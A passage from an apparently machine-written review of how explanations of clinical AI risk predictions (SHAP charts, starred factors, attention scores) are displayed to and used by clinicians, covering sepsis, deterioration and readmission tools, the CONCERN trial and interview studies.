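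Models that update their predictions continuously make the problem worse. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) uses the example of patients who spent seven days in intensive care with a few brief periods of high risk of circulatory failure. Each prediction has its own grid showing how much each input contributed at each time. With hourly predictions, one such patient would have 168 grids, and there is no easy way to combine them to show a pattern that lasted for hours.

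In a study published in 2026, researchers designed displays for this purpose and showed them to 206 clinicians in an online survey. Their model used the previous six hours of data to predict whether an intensive care patient would need a breathing tube and a ventilator within the next hour. It was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and used ten measurements that clinicians had selected. The researchers trained and tested it on the records of 4,608 patients, and it ranked patients by risk very accurately (AUC of 0.94).

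The researchers built this sample so that a third of the patients were intubated, which makes a model easier to train. The average prediction would be about 33% unless they corrected for this. Very few intensive care patients need a breathing tube in any given hour, so the risk shown could be far too high even if the model ranked patients extremely well.

The most influential measurement was the current concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving. A bar for oxygen, like one for antibiotics in a sepsis warning, may mainly reflect clinicians' own concern about the patient.

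The survey compared three ways to show SHAP values over time: a force plot, a bar chart and a heatmap that combined the measurements with their contributions in one grid. The results were:

| Display | Correct answers to comprehension questions | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | about 55% |

The heatmap was the hardest to understand after a brief look, with three times as many wrong answers as the force plot. But clinicians clearly preferred it and gave it the highest ratings for usefulness, ease of use and willingness to use it. The researchers think clinicians liked having the measurements and their contributions to the risk in one place, because with the other displays they had to connect a trend with its effect themselves.

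The comprehension scores may not be a fair comparison. Overall accuracy was 78%, but the unweighted average of the three scores is 86%, so the seven questions cannot have been spread evenly over the displays. The heatmap questions may also have been harder. A heatmap contains more information than a bar chart, so there is more to get wrong. Clinicians who used one every day would presumably learn to read it faster.

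The researchers recommend the heatmap partly because it suits a busy intensive care unit, but that is also where a display that people misread at first glance could do the most harm. A hospital might do better to show the simpler chart with the alert and put the heatmap one click away. The survey measured comprehension and opinions, not what clinicians did for patients, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

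The intubation model's densest display was popular, while the nurses and physicians in the ward experiment preferred short lists. These preferences may not conflict, because the intubation model had only ten measurements, compared with 55 in the ward model, and even its fullest display was fairly compact.

### When explanations disagree

Clinicians can find an explanation clear and like it even when it gives the wrong reasons for a warning. Brankovic and colleagues, whose evaluation is described in the first section, checked for this by comparing SHAP's top factor with the vital sign that later set off the hospital's own alarm. They also tried Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes a neural network's prediction back through its layers to give each input a share of it. Its top factor matched the alarm in 73% of correct warnings, slightly more often than SHAP's did for the same kind of model.

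The alarm records are a useful check because they do not come from the model, but they do not record the reasons a nurse or physician would have given. A clinician might have been worried about a patient's breathing several hours before low blood pressure set off the alarm. The model might also have been right to weight breathing more heavily at that point. The researchers relied on one specialist for the clinical interpretation.

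The match rates would be more informative alongside a simple baseline. If oxygen saturation caused half of all alarms, for example, a display that always listed it as the cause would match half the time without explaining anything.

One of the model's leading inputs was the number of vital signs in the patient's record. Nurses take more measurements when they are worried, and Brankovic and colleagues describe the input as a sign of how much care the patient is already receiving. It is a sensible predictor but an odd explanation, since it would attribute the patient's risk to the nurse's own frequent checks. It can also puzzle physicians. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that one physician, when asked about a different warning system, wanted to know what "vital sign frequency" meant.

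Different explanations of the same deterioration warning usually agreed on the top factor but rarely on the top three. Explanations agreed less often for a second set of models, which predicted whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. These explanations agreed on the top factor for 55% of patients and on the top two for less than 1%. There was no recorded cause of readmission to show which explanation was closer to the truth.

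SHAP was more consistent about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk, at least for the most important ones. The researchers trained a tree model and a neural network five times each and compared the direction of the SHAP values:

| Factors compared | Same direction, deterioration | Same direction, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Top factor | 99% | 97% |
| Top five | 86% | 75% |
| All factors | 58% | 41% |

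A clinician can have some confidence in the colour of the longest bar but very little in the colour of a short one. This supports the wish for brief lists, although a brief list from one method may leave out factors that another method would include.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because vital signs overlap and the record may lack the information needed to choose between two explanations. SHAP gave fairly stable results when the researchers retrained the same kind of model, whereas Deep Taylor Decomposition was the least consistent.

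The group became more cautious about explanations over time. In 2022, *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, which introduced the deterioration model, called explainability "an absolute necessity" for the widespread use of machine learning in medicine. The 2023 evaluation excluded warnings whose top factor was administrative and described the remaining explanations as "potentially reliable and actionable". It also set strict conditions for using an explanation to choose a treatment.

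In the later journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) reported almost the same range of match rates (47% to 80%) but reached a firmer conclusion. They judged the explanations untrustworthy as a guide to clinical interventions, though possibly useful for finding faults in a model. Since the match rates had barely changed, the conclusions differ mostly because of how high a standard the researchers thought an explanation should meet.

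One argument for a lower standard, given in the 2023 version, is that an explanation that is right half the time could still help someone who knows little about the patient, such as a doctor covering an unfamiliar ward at night, by at least suggesting where to look. But this doctor is also the person least able to tell which explanations are wrong.

In 2025, the group published a checklist for evaluating explanations in clinical tools (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*). According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, the checklist has 14 items, and its developers present it as a first step that still needs testing in clinical settings.

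### Two explanations for one correct warning

Several of the same researchers then asked clinicians whether the disagreement bothered them. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants looked at warnings about two patients, each shown with two lists of three factors from different attribution methods. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was the top factor on one list and missing from the other. For the other patient, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

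The disagreement did not bother most participants as long as the warning was accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would "probably always take that seriously" if a system flagged a problem, even with a poor explanation, because finding the cause was the staff's job anyway. Three participants pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision.

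This makes sense for a warning but would not for a drug recommendation. Whether the screen attributes the warning to breathing or blood pressure, the next step is to examine the patient, so a wrong explanation does less harm because someone is about to check it. Twelve of the 14 talked about using the explanation as a prompt for such an examination or as one consideration among many.

The researchers met the condition that warnings be accurate by choosing only correct ones, as Brown and colleagues had done, but a nurse on a ward does not yet know whether a warning is correct. If explanations are to help nurses judge this, it matters a good deal whether the explanations are true.

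Participants mostly judged the lists by whether they matched their own thinking. One senior doctor preferred a list because "it fits with my ground truth". Judging this way can help doctors reject a bad explanation when they have read the patient correctly, but if they have missed something, they may reject an explanation that would have helped them notice it.

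## Sepsis, deterioration and readmission tools in daily hospital use

In the studies discussed so far, clinicians read explanations because a researcher had asked them to. On a working ward, clinicians have other patients waiting and don't have to open a list of contributing factors. Several research teams have studied hospitals where warning tools were already in use. One of these tools gave no reasons for its scores, which makes it a useful comparison.

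### Sepsis Watch, a tool without explanations

Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch for its emergency department. Every hour, its model estimates how likely each adult patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. An iPad shows each patient as a coloured card: black for those who already meet the criteria, red for high risk, and orange or yellow for lower risk. A nurse from the rapid response team monitors the iPad remotely and phones the emergency physician about black and red cards. The physician, who doesn't see the screen, decides whether to treat.

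The hospital put a nurse between Sepsis Watch and the treating clinicians because staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications from an earlier automatic alert, which fired more than 100 times a day for some patients. Sepsis Watch also produced many false alarms, since only about one in five patients above the high-risk threshold had sepsis.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why the team that built the system did not try to explain its scores. The model was a neural network, and users could not reliably have followed how it worked. Regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, and experts often disagree about which patients have it. The point about treatment is reasonable, but it applies only once the physician has decided that the patient has sepsis. With so many false alarms, explanations might have helped with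 that decision.

The team tried to earn trust in other ways. They trained the model on the hospital's own records, presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and gave four clinical experts access during a three-month silent period before launch. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, inspired by drug labels, listed the model's accuracy, proper uses and several warnings, including that the model does not explain its high scores.

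An independently funded anthropologist conducted 27 interviews and observed staff for more than 30 hours. According to Sendak and colleagues, staff may have trusted the model too much at first, but adjusted with experience. So overreliance can arise, and perhaps fade, without any on-screen explanation. Sendak and colleagues give no figures for this change, and they were evaluating their own system.

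The nurses also began reading each patient's chart before phoning the physician, so that they could answer questions. The designers had not asked them to do this. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output does not. The nurses found reasons to suspect sepsis in the chart, not the reasons for the model's score. A physician deciding on treatment may well find the reasons in the chart more useful, but looking for them takes a nurse's time.

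For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven physicians at the hospital. The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did. Some physicians said they needed to know how and why it had reached a prediction. They sometimes asked the nurses, who couldn't tell them. One nurse described being asked why a patient who did not look septic was high-risk, and said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way."

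Without an explanation, physicians came up with their own. One was convinced that ordering blood cultures always led to a call an hour later, although the order meant only that the physician had already thought of infection. Antibiotics pose the same problem in a sepsis warning. SHAP values for those patients could have helped the developers check the physician's theory and, if it was right, change the model, without a busy physician having to read the values during a shift.

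The team later stopped requiring nurses to phone about patients whose physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. This addressed part of the complaint without explaining any scores. Even physicians who distrusted a warning said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

### TREWS and its starred measurements

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) explained its sepsis alerts on a page in the health record, which listed the measurements the model used, with the patient's values, and starred the most important ones. Physicians then confirmed sepsis, dismissed the alert or paused it until they knew more.

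The developers assigned the stars without using SHAP. They replaced each value with the population average, measured how much the predicted risk changed, and ranked the measurements by the size of that change. This is close to Occlusion-1, which uses a healthy patient's value instead of the average. They displayed no numbers. If the ranking ignored whether the risk rose or fell, a star could mark a value that had lowered the risk, although most clinicians reading a sepsis alert would probably take the star as evidence of sepsis.

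For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians had little time to explore the stars, and did not think understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decision. Some wrongly believed TREWS simply checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. One physician said knowing it was a machine learning tool that did data mining "will be more than enough".

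These clinicians trusted TREWS for other reasons. They had watched it work on their own patients, colleagues had recommended it, and they could question the development team. Several also wanted to know how the developers had tested it, and one emergency physician would have checked whether the test patients resembled their own.

It probably also helped that the patients already showed signs of illness. After feedback from clinicians, the developers set TREWS to send an alert only once a patient had an indicator of organ dysfunction, so staff could check the warning at the bedside. At Duke, physicians questioned warnings about patients who looked well. An explanation may matter more before a patient looks ill, though delaying alerts until signs are visible gives staff less time to act.

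Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts, whereas Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for most systems. Entering an evaluation did not necessarily mean agreeing with the alert, and only 38% of the evaluated alerts were for patients with confirmed sepsis. There was no version of TREWS without the stars for comparison, so the high response rate can't be attributed to them. The interviews suggest that the stars played a small part, if any.

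The Sepsis Watch and TREWS studies do not show that explanations are unnecessary. The hospitals, users and timing of the alerts differed, and people connected with each tool ran the studies. Explanations may also matter most when a tool is new, and the TREWS users were past that stage. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, intensive care clinicians looking at a prototype thought explanations were important for initial trust but less so as people became familiar with a tool. Interviews during the staff's first week with TREWS might have found more interest in the stars.

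### CONCERN and the nurses' own records

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' documentation that can suggest they are worried about a patient. For example, a worried nurse might measure vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires it every six, or withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow.

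Nurses and prescribers (physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners) see a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. Opening it brings up a second screen with five categories of contributing factors, their relative importance and the records behind them:

- the content of nursing notes
- how often nurses write notes
- how often they measure vital signs
- how often they comment on vital signs
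- whether and when they give medication

Most of these factors describe what nurses did rather than what is wrong with the patient. A physician can see from the screen that a nurse seems worried, but has to read the notes or ask the nurse to find out why.

*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with eight nurses and nine prescribers who had used CONCERN for one to six months. Many wanted to know which single value had turned a score yellow or red. The model combines many patterns, and the paper warns that presenting one as the cause would be inaccurate. Others were content using the score as a prompt. One physician said that after a red score they would check the vital signs and, if the heart rate had risen, visit the patient and ask the nurses about their concerns.

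Some clinicians questioned the factors, as developers hope they will. A nurse doubted that the frequency of notes could predict deterioration, because nurses on that unit wrote one at the end of each shift whatever had happened. A physician discounted a yellow score because the patient needed a lot of documentation for reasons unrelated to deterioration. Both objections are sensible, but a physician who knew the patient might have raised the second without seeing the factors.

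Some nurses changed their records, or said they would, to bring the score into line with their own view of the patient. One tried to include entries that counted towards the score, but it did not always change, and she worried about not "doing the algorithm correctly". Experiments with fixed written cases could not have revealed this behaviour. Once nurses know which inputs matter, they may start choosing what to record based on how it affects the score, and the patterns the model learned from their ordinary habits could become less reliable. This also adds paperwork, which CONCERN's designers had wanted to avoid. But a nurse who raises the score out of concern for a patient is arguably using the system as intended.

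Participants knew that the interviewer was on the CONCERN team, so they may have held back criticism. The pandemic had limited in-person training, and some participants understood the tool poorly. No participants worked in intensive care.

### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested whether the system helped patients. They randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals either to display the score or to continue with usual care. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays over a year at each site. A ratio below 1 in the table means a lower risk or a shorter stay on units with CONCERN:

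| Outcome | Ratio, CONCERN to usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.644 | 0.532–0.778 |
| Length of stay | 0.914 | 0.902–0.926 |
| Sepsis | 0.925 | 0.861–0.993 |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 1.249 | 1.093–1.426 |

According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died on the units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients.

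These rates match the number of patients whose first serious event was death (181 with CONCERN and 265 without). The survival analysis stopped following patients at their first serious event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Units with CONCERN had more of these transfers, so this way of counting could explain part of the difference in deaths. Earlier transfers may also have saved lives.

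The benefit, whatever its true size, can be attributed only to the programme as a whole. Clinicians in the usual-care units saw no score, so the trial did not compare scores with and without factors. The supplement to the trial's journal version, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025), also counts training sessions, posters, pocket cards and meetings with staff as part of the intervention. The coloured icon appeared on the patient list that clinicians saw on logging in, but the factors appeared only after a double-click, so a team could have acted on every red icon without opening them.

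According to the supplement, the original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months, in case documentation habits shifted in response to the score. An interim analysis at the first site found no need for an update, and the researchers kept the same version throughout. This suggests that the model's overall performance held up, but it doesn't rule out changes in how individual nurses wrote their notes.

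To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers could give some units the icon alone and others the icon with the factors. Deaths would be a poor outcome measure for such a trial, because if studying the entire programme took about 60,000 hospital stays, studying one screen within it would probably take many more. The researchers could instead measure how quickly staff respond to true warnings and how much time they spend on false ones.

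### Readmission tools that suggest an action

Staff have more time to respond to a predicted readmission than to a sepsis alert, since they can plan follow-up care before the patient leaves. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital Readmissions at a Regional Hospital* (Romero-Brufau et al., 2020) is a study of a commercial tool at a hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin. For high-risk patients, the tool listed risk factors and suggested actions.

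The hospital's readmission rate was 8.1% in the six months after it introduced the tool, down from 11.4% in the same months of the previous year. At similar hospitals without the tool, the rate fell from 9.3% to 8.8%. The relative reduction, adjusted for the fall at those hospitals, was about 25%.

Some of the fall in the readmission rate may have been a return to normal, because the hospital began with a higher rate than the others and the trial was not randomised. The study also could not separate the effect of showing the risk factors from the effect of the suggestions. If a tool lists "lives alone" and suggests a home visit, staff can arrange the visit without giving the risk factor much thought. A fair test would show some staff the score and the suggestions without the factors. None of the studies of Sepsis Watch, TREWS, CONCERN or this readmission tool did this.

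Some evidence suggests that a risk score alone is not enough to improve care. *Physicians’ Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure* (Casey, Reed and colleagues, 2023) cites the REVEAL-HF trial, in which an alert showed physicians a heart failure patient's risk of dying within a year. The alert changed neither physicians' decisions nor patients' outcomes, and the trial's researchers blamed the lack of specific recommendations. Their explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because they did not test an alert with recommendations.

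Casey and colleagues studied a heart failure tool in two California emergency departments. It gathered the relevant test results and medications in one place, estimated the patient's risk of a serious event within 30 days, and advised on drugs and on whether to admit. Of the 51 physicians who answered a survey, 48 agreed that the tool would improve outcomes, but only 31 reported using it during the three-month pilot.

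### The US regulator's independent-review test

American developers also have a legal reason to display contributing factors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts decision-support software for clinicians if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. This condition is part of the law, so it still applied after the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026.

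A list of factors is an obvious way to show the basis for a recommendation, whether or not it improves decisions. Sepsis Watch gives no rationale, according to its fact sheet, so it would have trouble meeting this condition. Adding a SHAP chart would not guarantee an exemption, because the software must also meet the other three conditions, and a chart of which inputs moved a score does not show whether the model was right to use them. The condition also concerns what clinicians are able to review, and TREWS users were able to review the starred measurements, although they rarely had time.

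## What clinicians asked for in interviews and focus groups

A list of contributing factors is little help to a clinician who has no time to read it or can't see how it applies to the patient. Several research groups have shown clinicians risk scores with explanations and asked what else they would need.

### The participants and the displays

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed intensive care and emergency staff in 2019. According to a summary in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022), the clinicians wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, check the model against their own medical knowledge, and know what to do next and when the model might fall short. Some would have accepted a less accurate model if it came with an explanation.

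Antoniadi and colleagues used these findings to write a survey for a Dublin clinic that treats amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Staff saw a patient's predicted risk of low quality of life, with a SHAP force plot of the model's three inputs. Only eight of the 28 people invited replied.

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* describes three focus groups in Pittsburgh with 21 staff who cared for critically ill children. They reviewed five SHAP displays for a model that predicted death in hospital. The displays differed in whether they used odds or percentages, whether they had bars or a force plot, and whether they grouped related inputs. Each came with a table of the child's values and a graph of them over time.

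*Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (Jacobs, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of a tool for choosing antidepressants. Several of the researchers had also run the antidepressant experiment. They interviewed ten primary care clinicians about a first version, redesigned it, and showed the new version to eight clinicians, four of whom had seen the first. The first version estimated how likely a patient was to stay on the same drug for three months and how likely they were to drop out of treatment early. It also charted the features behind these scores and listed suitable and unsuitable drugs.

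*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All 15 considered the same patient case. A model had used seven blood measurements to predict the patient's risk of a dangerous worsening of heart failure. The clinicians compared three explanations of the prediction: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals (changed blood values that would lower the predicted risk), and a rule from the Anchors method, which gives conditions that are enough to produce the prediction.

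These groups were small, and the researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts or a single hospital's mailing list. People who like new technology may be over-represented, although eight of the 15 German participants had never used AI at work. The interviews are useful for learning what clinicians find missing from a display, but not for estimating how many clinicians feel the same.

### Normal ranges, trends and average risk

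A SHAP bar for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, does not show whether the patient's level is normal. One German nurse said the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. A cardiologist said that for several measurements the direction of change matters more than any single value.

The Pittsburgh model used features such as "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning creatinine had risen by more than 0.35 since its lowest point. Staff wanted to see the current value, the lowest value and the exact rise, and suggested the plainer wording "Cr has increased since minimum value". They used the graphs to look for errors and to work out what was usual for that child.

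Clinicians also wanted context for the risk score. A predicted risk of 40% worried them more if they knew the average was 2%. A child whose risk had been high for days might concern them less than one whose risk was lower but had just risen. A German cardiologist said that an 83% risk alone meant little, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

SHAP already starts from the average, so it is easy to add. Normal ranges are harder to combine with SHAP, because a mildly raised lactate can still get a blue bar if the comparison patients are sicker. A clinician might well think this was a mistake unless the display identified the comparison group.

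### The patient's circumstances and wishes

Staff in Pittsburgh gave the example of a high predicted risk of death that came mainly from a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness. The score would worry them much less if the child was sedated and paralysed at the time. Staff considered information about treatments especially important for interpreting a prediction. The researchers left treatments out of their final design because they expected the surrounding health record to show them. This keeps the display short, but clinicians have to remember to check the record for treatments.

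Some of what clinicians want to know is not in the record. The intensive care clinicians in the think-aloud study wanted bedside tests, and the primary care clinicians wanted to consider patients' preferences, such as which side effects they most wanted to avoid. In the redesigned antidepressant tool, the clinician could add or remove a condition such as fatigue and see how the suitable drugs changed. Participants liked this, and some also wanted a printed sheet for the patient. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that clinicians and patients should be able to use such tools together, although they interviewed no patients.

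### A next step

The primary care clinicians generally found the chart of contributing features unnecessary. One said the features felt "a little random" and was not sure how they would change the patient's care.

The clinicians found the dropout score more useful because several could think of ways to respond to it, which were an earlier follow-up appointment, a gentler dose schedule, or counselling alongside the drug. Others could not think of anything they would do differently because of the score. The redesigned screen therefore listed these steps for patients in the top quarter of predicted dropout risk, and participants said the steps matched what they already did for patients they were worried about.

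The score for staying on the same drug was less popular. One clinician said it might make them more comfortable spacing out later appointments for a patient who looked stable. Another worried that such a patient could be suffering side effects at home without getting in touch. A score shown without a recommended next step can still affect care, because clinicians may choose a step themselves.

In Germany, six participants thought the counterfactuals could help them choose a treatment. One cardiologist said the table showed which "therapeutic paths" to pursue. But another warned that it might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain.

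Neither counterfactuals nor SHAP values show what a treatment would do, so a developer who wants to suggest a next step needs another source for it. Jacobs and colleagues took their suggestions from the clinicians they interviewed, and two specialists in psychiatric drugs wrote the rules for the drug recommendations.

### Guidelines, trial evidence and known failures

The primary care clinicians rarely brought up trust. When the researchers asked, the clinicians said they had no time to judge whether to trust a tool with a patient in the room. They would decide once whether to use it, based on trials, colleagues' experience or the backing of a medical society. Jacobs and colleagues replaced the feature chart with a link to a page on how they had validated the model. One participant wanted a trial showing that patients responded better, kept taking their medication and had fewer side effects.

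Even a well-tested model makes mistakes, and a favourable trial does not show which patients it is wrong about. The clinicians ran into this problem when the redesigned tool gave a high dropout risk to a patient who seemed fairly healthy. It also listed nortriptyline as acceptable, an older antidepressant that one participant would rarely consider even as a third choice. This kind of advice confused participants, and most eventually abandoned it, but they now wanted to know the reasons behind it.

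Jacobs and colleagues propose explanations that show how and why the model's advice differs from current guidelines, and that clinicians can open when they need them. Opening them only when needed would save time, but clinicians would mostly do so when the advice surprised them. If the model and the clinician had made the same mistake, the clinician would have little reason to check the advice.

The Pittsburgh staff who knew more about prediction models asked how the developers had built this one and how it compared with an existing score for child mortality. SHAP does not provide this information or show how uncertain a prediction is. Nine of the 15 German participants nevertheless commented favourably on what they learned from the SHAP chart about the model's accuracy, and five commented unfavourably. The chart divides up one prediction and would look just as tidy if the model were usually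 wrong. The researchers developed the German model on only 173 records and say it is not adequate for use on patients. Some participants may have believed that the chart showed how accurate the model was.

### A display that takes seconds to read

One cardiologist said that with a bar chart "you immediately know what matters". Participants also read the Anchors rule quickly, but it used only two blood measurements, and ten of the 15 considered it too simple. The internist said, "I already knew that." The counterfactual table was harder to read. Seven participants complained about the time it took, and six at first mistook its separate scenarios for a series of measurements over time.

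Eight of the 15 participants wanted a combination of explanations, such as a SHAP chart that appears automatically with counterfactuals available in one click. In Pittsburgh, all the staff preferred displays that took less effort, with risks shown as percentages and related inputs grouped. Nurses tended to like simple, fixed displays, while physicians preferred to explore the details.

Force plots caused problems in two of the studies. Some Pittsburgh staff found them confusing, so the researchers chose bars for the final design. Antoniadi and colleagues also switched to bars after their survey and added sentences describing how each input affected the risk. They did not report a second survey to check whether staff understood the new version better.

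### One SHAP list rewritten

These requests pull against one another, because every range, trend and reference takes time to read. The worked example from the first section shows what a compromise could look like. The patient has a predicted sepsis risk of 34%, and a bare SHAP list would read "lactate +14, respiratory rate +10". With invented details, a fuller display might contain the following:

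| What the clinician sees | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Sepsis risk 34%, up from 15% four hours ago; ward average 10% | Trend and average risk |
| Lactate 4.1 mmol/L (normal below 2), up from 2.2; raises the risk | Normal range and trend |
| Respiratory rate 28 per minute (normal 12–20), up from 19; raises the risk | Normal range and trend |
| Salbutamol given three times since 8 a.m.; can raise lactate | The patient's treatment |
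| Hospital protocol: examine for signs of infection, repeat lactate | Next step and guideline |
| Of 100 past patients with a score near 34%, 31 developed sepsis | Uncertainty |
| One click away: graphs, exact SHAP values, trial results, groups of patients for whom the model works poorly | Evidence and known failures |

Salbutamol is an asthma drug. An asthma attack could explain the fast breathing, and the drug could explain the lactate, so this patient may not have sepsis. The SHAP list alone would have looked convincing. However, someone has to write and maintain the rule that connects salbutamol with lactate, and a clinician could use the same line to dismiss a real infection in a patient with asthma.

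The display should make clear that the protocol and the drug warning do not come from the model. Otherwise, a clinician might assume that the model's prediction already accounted for the salbutamol. When most alerts are false alarms, suggesting tests may also lead staff to carry out many that patients do not need.

The final Pittsburgh design is a simpler version of the same idea. It shows the predicted and average risk at the top, followed by bars for groups of inputs, a table of values with their trends, and graphs. Selecting a bar shows the matching graph and highlights the matching row in the table. The design does not include treatments or next steps, and the paper does not report a test of whether staff make better decisions with it.

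### Checking the list against clinical knowledge

Although clinicians asked for more information, many still viewed SHAP favorably. Twelve of the 15 German participants ranked it first. All eight people who answered the Dublin survey preferred predictions with explanations, and seven said they would not use a system without them.

Clinicians also used the list to compare its factors with what they knew about medicine and the patient. The Pittsburgh staff considered a prediction less credible if it depended on a data error or a factor that made no clinical sense. This check could catch a coma score that was low because the child was sedated, or a model that treats asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia.

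Checking a SHAP chart against clinical knowledge works much less well when the listed factors look reasonable. A German cardiologist approved of the chart because it ranked NT-proBNP highest, as expected. But NT-proBNP is a standard marker of heart failure, so it could easily top the list whether or not a patient is about to get worse. A familiar factor at the top suggests that the model uses sensible inputs, but it doesn't show that the model has weighed them correctly for this patient or that nothing important is missing from the record.

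Checking whether the list looks plausible helps more when wrong predictions often come with odd-looking lists. Suppose 80 of 100 warnings are right, and the list looks plausible for 90% of the right warnings and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 72 right warnings and 16 wrong ones would have plausible lists, so about 82% of those 88 warnings would be right. That is barely more than the 80% a clinician could assume without reading the lists. If only 30% of wrong warnings had plausible lists, the check would be well worth the time, because about 92% of the warnings that passed it would be right.

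None of these interview studies measured that difference. In the German study, two experienced cardiologists confirmed before the interviews that the patient and the explanations were clinically plausible, so participants never faced a misleading SHAP chart.

The check can also make clinicians reject a real pattern that the model has found, because a list based on a pattern doctors don't know about might look wrong to them. Clinicians in a study of a more elaborate display responded to unfamiliar factors in both ways.

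### AICare and the clinicians who tried it

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a system with several features clinicians had asked for. It plots a patient's predicted risk across all their visits and ranks the factors behind the prediction. Clicking on a factor adds its history to the graph. A language model writes a short summary with advice, and another screen compares the patient with other patients.

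The importance scores come from attention rather than SHAP. Attention is a part of the neural network that learns how much weight to give each input. The scores range from 0 to 1, so they show how much a factor mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

The 16 participants worked in kidney medicine or obstetrics and included nurses and medical students. Each assessed ten past patients, five with AICare and five with a plain record without predictions. Some used AICare first and others second. The kidney specialists estimated the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and the obstetric staff estimated the risk of premature birth in women expecting more than one baby.

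| | With AICare | Plain record |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0–100) | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Seconds per patient | 118 | 113 |
| Correct assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The improvements in workload (p = 0.023) and confidence (p = 0.018) were statistically significant, but the differences in time and accuracy were not. The accuracy figures come from only eight clinicians at one hospital, who were right 29 times out of 40 with AICare and 25 times out of 40 without it (p = 0.62). The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients, so the clinicians could have done better by copying it.

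The accuracy comparison has other problems. It counted a clinician as wrong for giving a risk below 50% to a patient who died, although some patients with a risk below 50% do die. The model's published scores are consistent with three deaths among ten patients, but the paper's description of the cases gives five deaths.

Senior clinicians' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% with AICare, while junior clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to 60%. Each group had five or fewer people, and neither change was significant. The juniors' confidence rose from 3.00 to 3.69, which was also not significant (p = 0.073). If the same pattern appeared in larger studies, it would be worrying that junior staff grew more confident while making more mistakes.

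In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk graph more often than juniors did. Zhu and colleagues describe this as senior clinicians testing the model's reasoning while juniors used it to organise their own. This is plausible, but only three juniors had usable recordings, and cursor movements are weak evidence of what someone is thinking.

Participants rated the graph of risk over time the most useful feature, at 83 out of 100, which fits the earlier requests for trends. Several found it cluttered when it showed many measurements at once. One attending physician said the model's emphasis on sodium and the hormone PTH had "opened up my thinking". A more senior doctor distrusted the system because its high ranking of cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, contradicted what she knew. It is unclear from the study which of them responded correctly to the model.

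The written summary had more serious faults. It once flagged a digestive disease that the record listed as absent. An obstetrician wanted risks at particular weeks of pregnancy instead of general text, and a kidney specialist called the advice "boilerplate". Such generic advice may not satisfy clinicians who asked for a next step.

Zhu and colleagues included wrong predictions but did not report those cases separately, so overreliance could have gone unnoticed. The plain record had no risk score, so any benefit of AICare could have come from the prediction, the graph, the ranked factors or the summary.

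### Supporting the reasoning instead of the answer

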